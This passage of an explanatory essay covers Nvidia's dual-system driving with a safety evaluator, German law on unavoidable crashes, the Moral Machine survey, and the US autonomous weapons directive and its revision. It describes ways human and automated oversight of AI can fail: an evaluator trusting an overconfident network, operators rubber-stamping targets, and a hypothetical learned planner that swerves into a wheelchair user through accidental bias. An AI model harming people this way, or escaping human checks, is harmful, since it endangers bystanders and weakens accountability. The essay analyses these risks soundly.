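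In 2024 Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz wrote that nobody had yet built a safe driverless car by relying on more data alone. Tesla's robotaxis have since weakened that claim, but they haven't yet refuted it, because they have driven only 3.1 million miles, mostly at low speeds, and had remote drivers available.

### Nvidia's two systems

Nvidia sells end-to-end driving software but does not want it to work alone. In its safety report, it recommends adding guardrails and good estimates of the model's uncertainty. At the CES trade show in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company does this in the Mercedes-Benz CLA by running an end-to-end system alongside a conventional one with separate perception and planning.

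A third component, which Huang called a policy and safety evaluator, decides which of the two systems drives. If it is confident that the end-to-end system can handle the situation safely, that system stays in control. Otherwise the conventional one takes over. The car therefore follows one system's trajectory at a time. Averaging the two could steer it into an obstacle if one system planned to pass on the left and the other on the right. Because the evaluator makes the final decision, its design matters more than that of either driving system. Huang did not explain how much of it is learned. If it relies on the end-to-end network's own confidence, that network will keep control even when it is wrong, as long as its confidence is high.

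Suppose the end-to-end system makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 hours, the evaluator catches 99% of these choices, and the conventional system then drives safely in 95% of the cases it receives. The car would drive dangerously about once in 17,000 hours. Raising the evaluator's catch rate to 99.9% would improve this only to about once in 20,000 hours, but raising the conventional system's success rate to 99% instead would improve it to about once in 50,000.

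That improvement may be hard to achieve. The end-to-end system is most likely to be unsure in strange situations, which are also the ones engineers are least likely to have written good rules for. A conventional system that tried to drive normally past the geese could do worse than the network it replaced. It would be more reliable if it only had to slow down and stop, although stopping is not always safe. In the CLA, the driver must still supervise the car, so its record will not measure how well the two systems work without a driver.

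## Laws on lethal choices: unavoidable crashes in Germany and weapons in the United States

Tesla, Waymo and Nvidia decided for themselves how much authority to give their networks, but governments have set limits on two kinds of lethal choice. German law restricts how a driverless car may choose whom to endanger when it can't avoid a crash, and a US military directive governs weapons that can select their own targets.

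### Why the German commission would not write a rule for dilemmas

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a group of philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates to draw up guidelines for automated driving. The group, called the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules. Above all, it wanted developers to keep cars out of dilemmas through operating limits, better sensors and brakes, and defensive driving.

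If a car can't avoid doing harm, it must damage property or injure animals rather than injure people. The commission knew that this rule could go wrong, for example if a car avoided a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because cars could already follow it and because it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

The commission also banned any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge explains that a car that must hit either a child or an older person may not use their ages to decide which one to hit.

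The commission did not replace these features with another general rule for choosing between lives. It argued that such choices depend on the particular situation, including how the people in it behave, so they cannot be standardised in advance. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court that reviews the circumstances afterwards may still find the driver not culpable. A programmer must decide for every case beforehand, without knowing the circumstances.

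In the commission's example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to drive off the cliff rather than risk the children's lives. In an automated car, a programmer would already have made that choice for the person inside, and the commission thought this hard to reconcile with human autonomy even if the programmer chose well. It added that cars did not yet have the information to predict reliably who would be hurt and how badly.

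Better sensors may weaken that last reason, but they don't affect the others. But the argument has a gap, because leaving out a rule does not return the decision to a person. A Level 4 car has no driver, so its planner's other rules or its training will determine which trajectory it follows.

The commission thought that programming a car to injure as few people as possible might be justified if it lowered everyone's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can yet identify. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others, following a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. For cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can save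 only some of them, the commission reached no consensus and asked for more research.

### One crash under the 2021 law

Germany made part of this law in July 2021. According to the government's bill, published by the Bundestag, European approval rules at the time always assumed a driver. The new road traffic law requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The law does not specify whether the car should save the greater number of people, or whether passengers or pedestrians come first.

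Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 kilometres an hour) when a child runs out from behind a van 12 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the taxi needs 14 metres to stop, so it would hit her at √(14² − 2 × 7 × 12) = 5.3 metres per second, or 19 kilometres an hour. It could swerve left and miss her, but a tyre using all its grip to steer has almost none left for braking, so the taxi would hit whatever is on the left at nearly 50 kilometres an hour.

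| What is on the left | What the law requires or forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An empty parked car, and the taxi is empty too | The taxi should hit the parked car | Little |
| An empty parked car, and the taxi has a passenger | People come before property | How to weigh the passenger's risk against the child's |
| An 80-year-old man | The taxi may not swerve because the child is younger | Whether it may compare the likely injuries |
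| One adult, and three children are ahead instead of one | The taxi may not compare ages | Whether it may count people |

In the third case, the taxi should brake and stay in its lane, because most people survive being hit at 19 kilometres an hour and far fewer survive at 50. This choice is lawful because it depends on speed and would be the same if the child and the man changed places.

Even this reasoning is harder to apply if the two impact speeds are equal. Older people are more likely to die at a given speed, so a planner that used age to estimate injuries would tend to hit the younger person. That might reduce deaths, one of the law's aims, but it appears to break the ban on weighing personal features.

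The number of people hit also matters less in this scenario than the speed of impact. Three children hit at 19 kilometres an hour are more likely to all survive than one adult hit at 50 is to survive. If the brakes had failed, however, the taxi would hit the children or the adult at the same speed, and neither the law nor the commission gives a clear answer on what it should do.

Engineers could cover most of these cases with one written rule that requires the car to brake as hard as possible in its lane and swerve only into a space with nobody in it. They can check this rule for any list of objects, and the car never has to estimate anyone's age. A car following the rule would sometimes hit three people when swerving would have hit one, but the manufacturer wouldn't have to decide whose life is worth more.

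### How a learned planner could break the law by accident

A learned planner could discriminate even if nobody had written or intended a preference. Suppose it scores each trajectory by multiplying its confidence that a person is in the way by the square of the impact speed, which is proportional to the energy of the impact. The square is 28 if the taxi brakes and 196 if it swerves. If the planner's confidence is 0.9 for both the child ahead and a standing adult on the left, braking scores 25 and swerving scores 176, so the taxi brakes.

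If the adult were replaced by someone in a wheelchair, and the training data contained few wheelchairs, the planner's confidence that this is a person might be only 0.1. Swerving would then score 20, less than the 25 for braking, and the taxi would swerve into the wheelchair user at nearly 50 kilometres an hour. It would have treated a disabled person worse than a standing adult in the same place, although disability appears nowhere in its code. The law forbids systems that provide for such weighting, so a manufacturer might argue that an accidental bias doesn't count. If that argument succeeded, the ban would be much weaker for learned planners than for written ones.

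Developers can test for this without specifying what a person looks like. They can run the same simulated scene twice, changing only the age, sex or disability of one person, and check whether the car's choice changes. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent pairs without a change would show with 95% confidence that the choice changes in fewer than one pair in 1,000. The test has to alter the simulated sensor data, because altering only the list of objects that the planner receives would miss the perception error that caused the problem here. Treating every unidentified object as a possible person, as Cruise's collision software did, would also remove this bias.

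### What 40 million answers can settle

The Moral Machine, an online survey, is the best-known attempt to find out what the public wants. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 pictures of a driverless car about to crash, typically because its brakes had failed, and chose for each which of two groups should die. The pictures varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

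People's strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The German rules also put humans before animals, but they leave open whether to spare the larger group and forbid favoring the young. Preferences varied by region. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants chose to visit the website, and many were young men, so the results don't represent any country's population. Even a perfect survey would not settle what German law should allow, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majority preferences.

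A common objection is that such dilemmas are rare and that a car would struggle to recognise one in time. The taxi example supports this. With the same tyre grip, moving 2 metres sideways takes about 0.76 seconds, in which the taxi travels 10.6 metres. The taxi can stop if the child appears more than 14 metres ahead, and it can't get around her if she appears less than 10.6 metres ahead. A choice between braking and swerving therefore arises only in the roughly 3.4 metres between those distances, which the taxi crosses in a quarter of a second. Within that time it would have to identify everyone involved and predict the result of each option. Uber's software in Tempe had more than five seconds to classify Elaine Herzberg and still did not settle on a classification.

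The band is much longer on fast roads. At 30 metres per second, the taxi needs 64 metres to stop but only about 23 to move 2 metres sideways. The objection also applies only to dramatic choices between identified victims. A car constantly makes small choices about risk, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. If it consistently leaves less room for some kinds of people, the total harm could be far greater than the harm from all its brake failures.

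### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Weapons are designed to kill, so US policy concentrates on the role people play in the decision to fire. The policy, Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012, and its current published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets by itself, but it engages only those an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one formation of tanks, but "all tanks of this model" is too broad to count as a selection. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition.

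Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon. When the department revised the directive in 2023, the official in charge of the policy said that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system, Breaking Defense reported.

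Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before they enter service. At the first stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or ask an operator for input. At the second stage, the officials check the test results, the training, the operator's controls and the legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

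A changed version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This rule is sensible because an update to one function can expose a fault in another, as happened in Waymo's school bus recall. How many changes it covers depends on what the department considers substantial.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review:

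- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment during attacks that are too fast or too numerous for normal procedures.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review altogether.

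The directive therefore regulates the weapon's function and the procedure for approving it, but does not require deterministic control of the decision to fire. It requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which may be difficult for a large neural network. It assigns one official to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon, and leaves the requirements for AI to separate guidance. The car industry's standards committees had to make the same division.

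### How weapons differ from cars

Engineers can count any death a car causes as a failure, but a weapon may kill someone because it worked, so for weapons they have to count harm to the wrong people. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on facts that no sensor measures directly, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender.

Opponents also adapt to a weapon's weaknesses. Suppose its recognition system mistakes one unusual paint pattern in 10,000 for a tank. A similarly rare error in a car would stay rare, and a company could estimate its frequency by driving more miles. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every decoy, or on vehicles near a hospital. Engineers can then learn almost nothing from the old error rate, because the cases are no longer a random sample. The directive therefore calls for tests against adaptive adversaries, but testers can try only the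 tricks they think of.

A fallback is easier to write for weapons than for cars, because a weapon can usually hold fire when its target is uncertain, while a car in traffic may have no safe place to stop. This is why the directive can require a weapon to break off an attack when it can't stay within its limits. Holding fire has a military disadvantage, however, and the directive accepts it only up to a point. Under its definition of "failure", minimising unintended attacks does not mean never engaging targets.

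Holding fire can also kill people. Suppose 20 attack drones approach a base at 50 metres per second and its radar detects them 2 kilometres away, giving the defenders 40 seconds. If an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, the system can fire at only 8 drones before the rest arrive. An operator who supervises the whole engagement and can stop it is a more realistic safeguard, and the exemption for defensive weapons allows this. Restricting such weapons to equipment targets reduces the danger, although those targets can include aircraft with people in them.

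Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a related argument in September 2026 when he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is reasonable for a base under attack, but it would be much less convincing as a reason to let a weapon searching for targets in a town fire sooner.

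### A human decision for every attack?

Many governments and campaigners want a person to confirm each target. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, warns that weaker rules would increase harm to civilians and reduce accountability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), however, states that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a drone that needs permission for each attack may be useless where the fighting is heaviest, because jamming can cut its link to its operator.

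Part of this dispute is about error rates. Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are enemy tanks and the rest are civilian. It recognises 95% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. It will then flag 9 or 10 tanks and about 10 civilian vehicles, so about half the vehicles it flags are civilian, even though it classifies 99% of all vehicles correctly. If a person checks each target and catches 90% of the mistakes, about one civilian vehicle remains a target. If the person has grown used to approving the software's choices and catches only half of the mistakes, about five remain.

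A human pilot working alone might mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks and attack about 20. The software would then make fewer mistakes than the pilot, as its supporters say, but software checked by an attentive person would make far fewer than either alone. So evidence that machines make fewer mistakes than people is not enough to justify removing the check. Supporters would also have to show that the check catches few errors, or that the delay kills more people than the check saves. There is no public record of mistakes by autonomous weapons comparable to Waymo's crash data, so outsiders can't tell how often either is true.

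Human control does not guarantee good decisions either. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. It also reports that the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. If the strike was an American error and the official is right, a person approved it.

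The other part of the dispute concerns objections that apply however accurate the software is. In *Tod durch Algorithmus*, the legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) discusses the concern that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions could appear to endorse the view that some lives are worth less than others. For weapons, the objection is that a machine can't appreciate what it means to kill a person, so it treats the victim as an object even when it hits the right target. This objection is strongest for weapons aimed at people and much weaker for a system that shoots down uncrewed drones.

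### A policy under revision

US policy is moving towards more autonomy. The White House memorandum, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Adevărul, drawing on The Washington Post, reported that officials were still revising the directive in late September, after the deadline.

In April the Pentagon had also approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV, the doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor it. It suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, though it also refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command with an initial capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm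 up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

International rules are further off. At UN talks in September, the United States and Russia secured the removal of a draft requirement that a person verify targets selected by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably were also removed. On 21 November the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous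 weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), still wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest.

### Who answers for a death

German law does better than the US directive on the answerability test, mainly because it separates compensation from blame. A vehicle's keeper must insure it and is liable for the harm it causes, even when the keeper is not at fault. If the taxi kills the child, her family does not have to prove that the network was defective. The law also requires "technical supervision" by a human being who can switch the driving function off remotely and approve manoeuvres. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the industry association Bitkom, calls for companies to be able to fill this role. That would make fleets easier to run, but it could leave no individual clearly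 responsible for answering a car's request.

Blame is harder to assign. The ethics commission held that responsibility moves from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that set the rules. But it also compared driverless cars to airbags, whose manufacturer is not liable when one inflates wrongly and kills someone, provided it did everything reasonable to prevent such deaths. The death is still a wrong. A victim's family may therefore receive money even if no one is at fault.

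The US directive assigns responsibility to more people than German law does, but offers victims less. Those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, and department staff remain responsible for the AI they use. Suppose a commander releases a drone for two hours over an area where only enemy tanks should be, and it destroys a bus. The commander followed the procedure, the six approvals were in order and the developers met their test requirements. If everyone took appropriate care, no one has clearly broken the directive, and it has no equivalent of the German rule that a vehicle's keeper must pay even when not at fault. The June memorandum has no such rule either. Its section on accountability holds commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention mistaken attacks.

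The officials may also be reviewing the wrong component. CSIS points out that people still tend to apply the directive's definition to the drone or missile, but software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may soon make the decision to strike, and the drones would only carry it out. CSIS wants the revised directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its aim is to speed up the use of autonomy, but critics of autonomous weapons also have good reason to support the proposal, because it would require named officials to approve the software that chooses whom to attack.
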